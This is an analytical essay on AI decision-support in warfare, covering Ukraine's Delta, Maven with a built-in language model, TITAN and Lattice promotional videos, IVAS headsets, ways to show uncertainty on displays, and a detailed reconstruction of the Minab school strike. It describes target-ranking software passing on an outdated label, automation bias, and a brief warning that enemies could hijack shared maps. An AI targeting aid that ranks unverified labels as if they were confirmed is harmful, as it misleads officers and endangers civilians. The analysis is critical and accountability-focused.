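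Before Delta, relaying a target could take as long as 72 hours, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for innovation, Yurii Myronenko, told Business Insider in *Ukraine's digital war tool*. By August 2026, Ukrainian forces could plan and carry out a drone strike in three to five minutes, according to NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, which summarises a New York Times report. These figures measure different things, and Ukraine has acquired vast numbers of drones in the meantime, so Delta cannot explain the whole difference. Igloo White also took about five minutes. A short strike time shows that a force can act on its picture of the battlefield before the picture goes out of date, but it doesn't show that the picture is accurate.

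Checks after strikes provide better evidence that Delta's picture is often right. According to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*, the Ukrainian minister Denys Shmyhal said that units had used the system to verify more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets, about a quarter of them enemy personnel. This is a government's own count in wartime, but it shows that the system records results as well as targets. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* that Ukraine also rewards drone units with points for verified kills, and that a newer app, Mission Control, feeds data into that scheme. The points give crews a reason to record what happened, but they favour results that a camera can confirm, so a unit that prevents an attack without destroying anything may earn little. This bias is milder than the one in Anbar because destroying Russian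 equipment is part of Ukraine's strategy.

### When the links fail

Delta's map depends on data links, and both armies jam them. There is much less public evidence about how the map performs under jamming than about how fast it is in good conditions. Both sides now fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming cannot affect, and this is an indirect sign of the problem. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026* describes how Ukraine adopted this Russian innovation and extended its range.

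In July 2025, the Starlink satellite network, which Ukrainian units rely on for internet access, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance. Units kept fighting during the blackout, but headquarters lost much of the live view that makes the shared picture useful.

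A partial failure may be harder to notice. A minute of drone video is about 15 megabytes at modest quality, while a symbol with a short text record might need one kilobyte. On a weak connection the symbol will arrive and the video may not, so officers could have a map that looks normal but lack the video they would use to check it. Symbols can also go out of date. If jamming drives away the only drone over a wood, the map can still show a tank that was there an hour ago. Checking Delta's time stamps helps officers notice this.

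### Observed use and fiction

Professional journals often introduce such systems with a story. Matei and Reed open with Captain Mykola Shevchenko, an intelligence officer east of Bakhmut, who is looking at an uncluttered display of threat levels and confidence scores. The AI suggests that a halted Russian column is preparing an artillery position. He requests a strike through Delta, and it lands moments later. According to the first endnote, the scenario is fictional and refers to "present or near-future capabilities". The story helps explain what the writers want, but it is not evidence that Delta can infer a column's purpose.

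People do much of the work of keeping the battlefield picture current. In the underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, the reporter for *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* saw dozens of screens, duty officers typing data into laptops, and one officer coordinating units while wearing three headsets. Modern War Institute describes most of the autonomy in Ukraine as narrow and says systems that search for, choose and attack targets by themselves are still uncommon. The map is also not the only one in use. Artillery units adopted another program, Kropyva, early on, and it remains among the three most-used combat systems, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

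This matters for countries that want to copy Delta. The German army tried the system in drone exercises, according to Safronov's *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System* (2026). On 24 November 2026, Ukraine announced that Germany had signed a letter of intent that would make it the first foreign country with access. Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026). It will therefore get the software without the thousands of people who enter reports into it every day.

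### Facts and what counts as knowledge

Some of the disagreement between critics and practitioners is about facts. Work expects AI to reduce misidentification, while Suchman expects it to make matters worse. Investigators could test these predictions by visiting the sites of strikes planned with and without the software. Similar investigations could show whether raids like those in Anbar reduced attacks or provoked them.

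Military writers and their critics disagree less about complete knowledge than they seem to. Some officers did promise something like it, including Admiral William Owens, who co-wrote a book in 2000 claiming that technology could let commanders see a "battlefield" as large as Iraq. But Madison and colleagues promise much less, as do Matei and Reed, so Suchman's critique of omniscience applies to only part of the profession.

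A deeper disagreement concerns what a commander has to know. For an officer using Delta, a symbol counts as knowledge if it correctly shows a vehicle's type and where it was a few minutes ago. That standard works fairly well at a front line between two uniformed armies, where a Russian tank is an enemy tank whoever drives it. In Anbar, a unit could find the right man in the right house and still not understand the province, because people had several loyalties and changed them. Delta's success therefore does little to refute Suchman, whose examples come mostly from counterterrorism, and the failure in Anbar is not much of a guide to how well Delta works.

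In *Openings* (2018), Suchman argues that the laws of war presuppose the ability to judge a situation but do not explain how to do it. A soldier or program applying a rule against attacking civilians must still determine who is a civilian, and someone must decide what to assume when nobody knows. Officials told the New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Suchman would instead presume that everyone killed was innocent until the government proved otherwise. If a strike killed ten men, and intelligence identified two as fighters and one as a farmer but could not identify the other seven, the first rule would count nine combatants and the second would count two.

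## What the display shows, hides and recommends

The seven men whom nobody could identify also need a symbol if they are to appear on a commander's map. The NATO standard includes one for unknown identity, a yellow shape like a four-leaf clover. An officer who sees seven of these knows that somebody still has to find out who the men are. If the software counts them as combatants, the officer sees seven red diamonds and may never learn that nobody had identified the men.

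Security scholars use "interface" to mean the place where a person interacts with a computer's data, including the map, menus and buttons on a screen. Unlike a photograph or a film, an interface lets the user act through it. In the public demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, for example, a user can order a strike and then watch its effects on surveillance feeds.

An interface that makes data legible also amounts to a claim about what is true. E-International Relations' *Colonial Politics of Digital Security Interfaces* makes this point about crime maps and terrorism databases, which show fluid or invisible things as fixed and lose the nuances that do not fit. A tidy layout makes the claim more persuasive. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, in *Data Feminism* (2020), criticise the common assumption that a plainer chart is more neutral and therefore truer.

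A map can show an incident in the right place and still mislead users about what happened. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has since 2011 collected reports from its operations in an application whose map shows border incidents as green dots. In 2022 Lighthouse Reports, Der Spiegel, Le Monde and other media revealed that the records listed some incidents as "prevention of departure", which suggests that another country had stopped the boats before they reached European waters. The journalists found that Greek authorities had actually forced the people back towards Turkey, with Frontex's involvement. But the database also helped outsiders expose the practice.

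### Showing, ranking and recommending

A display can show an object, rank it against others or recommend what to do about it, and each calls for a different check. Suppose a map shows 40 vehicles near a river, including a lorry on a bridge. An officer who doubts the lorry's symbol can open the drone image it came from. If the software ranks the lorry third among the 40, the officer also has to know what the ranking is based on and look at a few vehicles near the bottom of the list. If the software recommends hitting the lorry with artillery, the officer also has to think of options that are not on the screen, such as sending a patrol or leaving the lorry alone.

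In the demonstrations CSIS describes, the user selects a target and then compares weapons. The comparison covers only how to strike, so the user must already have decided whether to strike. Users can always close the window, but the table lists three weapons and has no fourth row marked "do not strike" to remind them of that.

Maven's display also sorts what it shows by colour. According to the online encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven*, yellow outlines mark potential targets, while blue ones mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A protected hospital and an American tank can therefore get the same colour, because the user should not fire at either. This scheme is sensible for someone about to launch a missile but would work poorly for someone planning where to send ambulances.

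### The demonstrations of TITAN and Lattice

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze studied in detail two publicly available videos that companies made about such displays. One, from April 2024, advertises Palantir's TITAN, the Army's ground station for combining sensor data. The other, an eight-minute film from May 2023, promotes Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy, software for directing groups of drones and other robotic vehicles. They asked the same questions of each video, including who appears in it, how it depicts the people, the software and the surroundings, and whether it mentions an enemy. They looked for themes and did not count how often anything appeared. For context, they also examined the companies' other videos, interviews and articles.

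In the TITAN video, a Palantir engineer describes a dark vehicle against a black background, surrounded by a web of white dots that presumably represents the AI. The software is supposed to suit any terrain, so the video shows desert, forest, tundra and a ruined city, all without people. It then shows the user's screen, where a cursor moves between maps, satellite images and tabs. The engineer says combining data produces "more complete, higher confidence targets for users to review".

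Anduril's film opens with the company's chief strategy officer warning that America is losing its ability to deter a great power. Red and blue pins move across a map of south-west England, and computer-generated aircraft hunt a red dot between empty mountains. A former Navy pilot says the machines will work "under human supervision". The only supervision the film shows is an officer working on a laptop at a desk.

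Neither video shows a wounded person, a civilian or a mistaken identification. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze conclude that the companies present war as clean, precise and controllable. They also note that the Lattice film opens with a promise of deterrence but is mostly about how to win a fight.

Their larger claim is that such videos give companies "epistemic authority", meaning that other people accept them as experts on what future war will be like. They argue that decision-support software is abstract, so a company has to build a virtual world to show it at work, and the company decides what that world contains. Engineers and former officers then explain the product, which makes the company look expert in both technology and war. In their account, viewers come to treat the company's vision as knowledge, and governments feel they have to buy the software to survive and to defend democracy.

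The last step has the least support. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze did not interview viewers or officials, and they acknowledge that not every viewer will accept the message. As evidence that Anduril has been persuasive, they point to its investors and government contracts. Anduril has since won more contracts, including an Army deal worth up to $1.8 billion to expand a new command-and-control system (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*). But the Army might have bought the software because it worked well in trials. The TITAN video cannot have won Palantir the main TITAN contract, which the Army awarded in March 2024, a month before the video came out.

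In an interview that Vanderborght and Nadibaidze quote, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that ChatGPT had helped convince people that AI could do things they had not believed possible. Officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, which is more persuasive than watching a film.

The omissions also arise partly because the videos are promotional. The screen that a headquarters uses seems to show more in at least one respect. Maven marks no-strike zones, and decision-support tools can estimate how many bystanders a strike might harm, so civilians appear there as numbers and boundaries. An officer can act on those numbers by choosing a smaller bomb or calling off the strike, even though, as Vanderborght and Nadibaidze would probably reply, a number conveys very little about a person.

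### What is known about screens in use

Evidence about displays in use is scattered. The US Army plans an eight-hour practical course for soldiers who will operate Maven (US Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Eight hours is probably enough to learn the menus. To judge how far to trust the symbols, soldiers would also have to learn how often each detector is wrong and in what conditions, but the public description of the course mentions only practical use.

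Research on European borders suggests how patchy the data behind such screens can be. Claudia Aradau's project, summarised in CORDIS's *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, combined observation with interviews of border authorities, lawyers and migrants. It found that officials often did not collect information, did not share what they had collected, or shared it in a form that others could not read. Lindsay's account of the task force in Anbar describes much the same problems in the military data behind its target slides.

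### When software writes the summary

Huelss discusses an April 2023 Palantir demonstration of a chatbot for military users. In it, an operator learns that enemy equipment is gathering near friendly forces and asks the chatbot what unit it might be. The chatbot returns an armoured attack battalion as the probable answer. The operator sends a drone, which finds a tank, and then asks the chatbot for three ways to target it. The chatbot generates three options, which are an aircraft, long-range artillery or a team with anti-tank missiles. The operator passes these to a commander, who chooses one.

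In this case, the commander chooses among three attacks because the operator asked for ways to target the tank. If the operator had asked what the enemy might be doing and how to respond, the list might have included moving the friendly troops. The wording of a request can therefore settle part of a decision before the commander sees the options, and the commander will not know this unless the screen shows the request along with them.

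Gaps are also harder to notice in a written summary than on a map. An area of the map without symbols looks empty, so somebody may ask whether a sensor has covered it, but a paragraph does not show where a fact is missing. Omissions from a summary are much harder to find than false statements, just as missed launchers are harder to find than false symbols. Suppose a language model condenses 60 reports into five sentences, each linked to its source reports. An officer can check the sentences in a few minutes and catch an invented detail, but would have to read all 60 reports to find out whether the model left out one that contradicts the others.

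American intelligence analysts are supposed to write "likely" only when they put the chance between 55 and 80 per cent. But a language model may write "likely" because such reports usually contain the word. Readers cannot assume the word has its official meaning unless developers have tested how often the model's "likely" statements come true.

These problems do not make software worse than a staff officer. A commander with ten minutes cannot read 60 reports, and a tired officer will also leave things out. The officer can explain afterwards why a report seemed unimportant, though people's explanations, like a model's, are not always accurate. A model can at least write a second summary on request, containing only the evidence against the first.

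The NATO and American versions of Maven both include language models. Janes reports that Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, called for care in "pouring data in and pulling data out". The model can also change. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps said in March 2026 it would not use Anthropic's Claude within Maven. Officers who have learned what one model tends to get wrong have to learn this again for its replacement, even if the screen looks the same.

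The Marine Corps ordered all its units to use a new reporting tool, the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), from 7 July 2026. ODIN runs inside Maven and replaces situation reports that Marines wrote and compiled by hand. Marines enter structured data points instead of a narrative, and AI tools combine them on a continuously updated dashboard (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). This aggregation does not require a language model to write anything.

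Structured data are easier to check than a summary. If a dashboard shows that 14 of a unit's 20 vehicles are working, an officer can ask which six are not. But a form collects only what its designers thought to ask for. A lieutenant might write that the road is open but that the villagers, who usually come out to wave, stayed indoors. A form may have a field for the state of the road but none for the villagers' absence, which could be the best warning of an ambush. A box for free text would solve this only if somebody read it. With hundreds of reports a day, the obvious way to read them all is to have a language model summarise them, which brings back the problem of checking a summary.

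### Symbols on a soldier's own sight

Some displays sit in front of a soldier's eyes and lay symbols over the view ahead. The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), developed from Microsoft's HoloLens headset, combined night vision with a map, a compass and the positions of other soldiers, and could also show the picture from a rifle's sight. Soldiers would not have to look down at a device during a fight.

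In daylight, someone wearing such a headset can compare each symbol with the thing it marks, which a commander in a distant headquarters cannot do. In the dark, or when the thing is behind a wall, the wearer may see only the symbol, so small errors matter a great deal. If the headset's measured direction is off by two degrees, a symbol 100 metres away moves by about 3.5 metres, which is enough to put a friendly marker on the wrong person.

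In June 2022 the Army tested IVAS 1.0, the first production version of its situational-awareness headset, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment, and soldiers also tried both sets of equipment on firing ranges by day and by night. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* that the company did better on the mission without the headset. On the range where soldiers worked in pairs, they hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them when using the headset. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache or eyestrain. Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

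Three missions are too few to prove much, and DOT&E later wrote that it could not determine the headset's operational effectiveness. The firing range results are stronger evidence, but they reflect the whole device, including its weight, narrow field of view and poor performance in low light, so they cannot show whether the symbols themselves helped or distracted users.

The IVAS programme cost an estimated $1.8 billion, and nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Army told Task & Purpose (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*) that a later version, IVAS 1.2, had improved enough but cost too much to produce in quantity. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) quotes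 the auditors' finding that 1.2 did not adequately fix the problems users had reported. An independent field test might have settled the disagreement, but the Army cancelled the one planned for April 2025, according to DOT&E.

The successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. Army Rangers tried Anduril's first version near Seattle in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). This version combines glasses made with Meta and Oakley with a bar of night-vision sensors that folds down over them. Anduril considers this design wrong for night use and is replacing it with a digital display closer to the eye. It expects tests of the new version to begin in late January or early February 2027, and says the Army could choose a design for production in fiscal year 2028. The Army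 has not yet let Anduril release the Rangers' comments, so the public information about how well the glasses work comes from Anduril.

A rival company, Rivet, has delivered 70 prototypes of its own smart glasses, according to its chief executive (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Rivet imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent, which would command robots and drones. The glasses would then be a small command post, with the same problems of ranking and recommendation as a large one, but the soldier would have much less time to think about them. The Congressional Research Service also warns that an enemy who took control of such a system could alter the shared map or make the system misidentify people, and so lead soldiers to shoot their own side.

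### Putting doubt on the screen

If displays look more certain than the data behind them, designers could show the uncertainty, for example by mapping each symbol's confidence score, the age of the last sighting and the areas that no sensor has covered. One objection is that this would add more information for a commander who already has too much to look at.

Experiments suggest that showing a computer aid's confidence can help the people using it. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), two groups of 15 instructor pilots used an aid for dealing with ice in a flight simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw the changing confidence stalled less often and were more likely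 to reverse their first response when it did not work.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, describes a simulation that is closer to the battlefield. Its 24 participants used an aid that identified friendly soldiers by their transponders and labelled everyone else "unknown". An unknown person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. Those who were told adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately.

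Knowing when to trust a model does not always lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the model but did not make their final answers more accurate. The participants may have known too little to correct the model when it was unsure. An officer who sees a confidence score of 0.51 but has no other image to open or sensor to send is in a similar position. These experiments support showing confidence scores to people who can act on them, although none tested a headquarters with hundreds of symbols on its map.

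Showing uncertainty can clutter a map, depending on how designers do it. Suppose a map has 200 symbols. Printing a confidence score, an age and a source count beside each would add 600 items, too many to read at a glance. If the software instead marked only symbols with a score below 0.7 or a last sighting more than 20 minutes old, it might mark 60. But the other 140 would then look certain, and some of them would be wrong too.

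A single age limit for data would not suit every object. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes, while a bridge will be in the same place. A building does not move either, but its use can change, and old data about a building are an issue in the Minab school strike.

On Anduril's glasses, a short press on the control brings up basic information, a longer press brings up more detail, and releasing it clears the view. A headquarters map could limit clutter in a similar way, by giving a doubtful symbol a faded outline and showing its score, time and image when the user clicks on it. This would suit doubts about symbols already on the map, since the user has something to click on.

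The display could shade ground that no sensor has covered recently. Shading would not reveal launchers that the detector missed on ground it did cover, but the software could estimate their number. In the earlier example, the strict detector put 100 symbols on the map, 80 of them correct, and found 80 per cent of all launchers. Dividing 80 by 0.8 gives a total of 100 launchers, so the display could warn that about 20 were missing from the map.

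The warning's accuracy would depend on how well the detector's tests matched current conditions. Suppose there are 100 launchers, and snow cuts the detector's success rate from 80 to 40 per cent while false symbols stay at 20. The map now shows 60 symbols, 40 of them correct. Software still using the old test results would assume that 80 per cent of the symbols, or 48, were correct, then divide by the old success rate of 0.8 to estimate a total of 60 launchers. Officers would read that about 12 launchers were missing from the map, when 60 were missing.

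## What targeting staff could know before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. US records still listed the building as military, although satellite pictures had shown its separate walls and gates for about ten years.

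### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces used the Maven Smart System to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The White House said US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It called all of them legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

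Senior officials said they used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose which weapons to use on them. With Anthropic's Claude built in, the system could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said such tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

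Accounts differ on how much of the target selection was done by software. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers find points of interest. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed base like the one in Minab would probably have come from a list the United States has compiled over decades. The accounts are compatible if many of the software's "suggestions" were entries it had reordered from that list.

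### The morning of the strike

Air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials. Staff at the school started calling parents at about 10, a resident of Minab told Amnesty International (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). About 15 minutes later the government announced that all schools were closing. A satellite picture from 10:23 shows the school undamaged.

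Iranian officials put the strike at 10:45. According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class remembered a missile hitting the school steps at about 11:16 and another hitting the building less than a minute later. Her time fits better with the first social media posts, which appeared shortly after 11:30. She described two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three. Many parents were still on their way to the school when the missiles hit.

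The death toll is also disputed. Airwars identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The county prosecutor's April count of 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus, replaced an official count of 168. Iranian officials had told reporters in March that at least 175 people died. Early counts were bound to be uncertain because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, according to a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission.

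The missiles apparently hit what planners had aimed at. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The nearest building hit inside the base was about 74 metres from the school. In Suchman's terms, the weapon accurately hit a wrongly identified target.

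### Ten years of pictures and an old label

Amnesty's satellite pictures show the building inside the base in October 2013, behind a wall with raised guard posts. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, the guard posts beside it were gone, and it had three gates of its own. Pictures from 2017 and 2018 show painted grounds like those of other local schools. One from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, shows people in front of the building. A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty that the building had once been the base's headquarters, so the military label was probably correct when first applied. Amnesty also faults the Iranian authorities for putting a school next to a military base.

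The United States therefore did not lack sensors. Here, unlike at Kunduz, an image could have exposed the mistake. Even an ordinary commercial image would have raised the question of whether the building was military, at least for someone with no fixed idea of what it was. But an analyst who expected a barracks might take a painted court for the soldiers' sports ground. The new walls and gates are also easier to notice when compared with the 2013 image.

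Other evidence needed no satellite. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The planners got the old label from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's code marked the building as a military target, and that officers at US Central Command used the outdated data to create coordinates. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against imagery from the NGA. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so. The DIA had not made Iran's navy a priority and had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

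An intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems did not exchange data properly.

Reviewers should have had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. They normally recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former military officials told Albergotti. If they notice an anomaly, they can have computer vision software compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel. It was unclear in March whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

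EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg investigation that cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review and gave Maven a larger role in the strike. According to Bloomberg, the software recommended the site among the targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

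No public account describes the screen that targeting staff used. Based on the reported facts, an officer would have seen a location, a label identifying it as an IRGC facility, and a recommendation to strike it. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether the display also showed how old the label was.

Even the date on a record could have misled the officer. Suppose an analyst classified the building in 2013 and a satellite photographed it again in December 2025. If the software showed only the latest update, the record would look less than three months old, although nobody had reconsidered the building's purpose for 12 years. To avoid this, the display would need to date the image and the classification separately.

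### What the planners had to find out

The law of war requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, though it does not require them to be right every time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, finds it hard to reconcile that duty with a label that was years out of date. The base was a fixed site, and unclassified satellite pictures showed the change. Under US doctrine, targeting officers should also review current intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a database code.

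Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who receives only the DIA's label has no reason to object. Several people can therefore approve a target in good faith without anyone checking whether the label is correct, since each may assume that someone else has done so.

The UN mission judged the failure more severely. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. The White House and State Department rejected the findings.

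Before the mission reported, Just Security argued that a war-crimes prosecution under the International Criminal Court's statute was unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the targeting process seemed to have known that the building was a school. It called dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. The mission and Just Security agree that the planners could have found out that the building was a school, but differ partly on how much a person must know to be guilty of a war crime.

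### Stale data, a missed note or too much trust

The explanation given in March was human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists for failing to notice changes in the imagery or add public information to the database. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since it can compare far more images than people can and search the web. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. But this was an early account, and Albergotti's description of how the base became a target rests largely on how the United States normally chooses targets.

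The analyst's note complicates that explanation. If someone recorded the changes, the military had the information and lost track of it. The task force in Anbar had the same problem with its million files. A connected system like the one JADC2 is meant to provide is a sensible remedy if it links analysts' notes to the target data.

Bloomberg's sources accept that the intelligence was out of date, but they also blame over-reliance on Maven and the absence of the civilian-harm specialists. Their account deserves more weight than the first anonymous briefings because it is later and comes from people involved in the review. But it is still a second-hand account of an unpublished document, from people who may want to protect their own part of the organisation. An officer who approved the target could benefit from blaming the software, and an official responsible for buying the software could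 benefit from blaming the database.

These explanations are mostly compatible. All of them start with an outdated label, but they disagree about whether Maven made people less likely to check it. The headlines blamed either people or AI. Albergotti's blamed "Humans — not AI", while that of a September newsletter, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), attributed the opposite view to the Pentagon, which had published nothing. The newsletter's text also lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

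### Can software cause an error by passing it on?

A force can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 an American air strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the target. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin. The embassy bombing does not rule out that Maven made a difference at Minab.

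One way to test whether something caused the strike is to ask whether the strike would have happened without it. If the label had been correct, the school would have come off the target list, according to the military experts Albergotti consulted. It would also have come off if somebody had checked the label against a recent picture and recognised a school. It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. If planners had already chosen the building for the first day, Maven's recommendation may have changed nothing. If Maven moved the building from a much longer list to the first day's targets, the software was one of the causes, even though it added no false information.

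Software can also make an old label look as if someone has checked it. Just Security argues that if Maven used the DIA's codes without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake, giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create.

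Suppose a list contains 1,000 buildings, 20 of them with wrong labels. A program that compares every label with a current picture and catches nine out of ten mistakes leaves 2 wrong labels, while one that accepts the labels and ranks the buildings by military value leaves all 20. Both produce a list of recommended targets, but a recommendation based on the ranking alone gives an officer no more reason to believe the label. The ranking might even favour a wrongly labelled building, since a supposed headquarters ranks higher than a supposed storeroom.

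If Maven worked like the ranking program, its recommendation repeated the evidence in the old record and added none of its own. This is worse than the NSA's slide about Ahmad Zaidan, where the score came from different data than the earlier suspicion. An officer who treated Maven's recommendation as confirmation would have misunderstood what the software did, even if it worked as designed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as intended, and that people may have been unable to keep up with them.

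Haste is a weak explanation for the choice of this target, because the base was not going to move and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Speed may still have mattered when staff assembled the first day's list, which took minutes with Maven instead of hours, according to Bloomberg's sources. A planner who compiles a list by hand has to open many of the records and may notice something strange. A faster process can remove that accidental check without anyone intending it.

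Producing more targets can also lead to more mistaken strikes, even if each target is less likely to be wrong. If an older process produced 250 targets a day and 2 per cent were wrong, it would cause 5 mistaken strikes a day. A newer process with half the error rate that produced 1,000 targets a day would cause 10. Albergotti, who thinks machines may prove safer than people on average, acknowledges that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

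On the public evidence, people created the error by failing to update the label, and it probably entered the first day's plan through Maven. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the recommendation, the software played some part in the strike, but the evidence doesn't show that the same staff would have spared the school with older tools.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The Pentagon probably holds records that could decide between them. They would help most if the inquiry compared what happened with what each explanation predicts:

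| Record | If stale data alone explain the strike | If over-reliance on Maven contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Date when planners chose the building for the first day | Before Maven recommended it | After Maven recommended it |
| What reviewers opened in the last two days | A recent picture, which they misread | The recommendation but no recent picture |
| The analyst's note | Out of reach of the planners' systems | Within reach, but nobody looked for it |
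| Wrong labels on lists that staff compiled without Maven | Just as many escaped notice | Fewer escaped notice |

If nobody opened a recent picture, computer logs alone would not explain why. The reviewers may have shown automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or their unit may have lost staff and had no time to look. Investigators would need to interview the reviewers and find out how they treated other targets on the same list.

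The inquiry began in March and has questioned service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the case. A US official told the Associated Press in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. President Trump nevertheless said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

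Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon seems not to have released them by early December.

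Even after publication, Minab would be a single case. It disproves any claim that a human in the loop guarantees up-to-date knowledge of a target, but it cannot show how often Maven's users make such mistakes. A process that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still produce 13 wrong targets out of 13,000. A much less reliable process could also appear accurate for months, because few of the other sites have been examined nearly as closely.

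Comparing many strikes is more informative, but it can be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced early AI into its targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the increase was due to AI.

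The Pentagon could measure one part of the problem, the share of listed targets that are civilian buildings, without studying any strikes. It could draw 500 buildings at random from its target lists and ask analysts who had not seen the labels to classify each one from recent pictures and public records. If 10 turned out to be civilian, a list of 13,000 would contain about 260.

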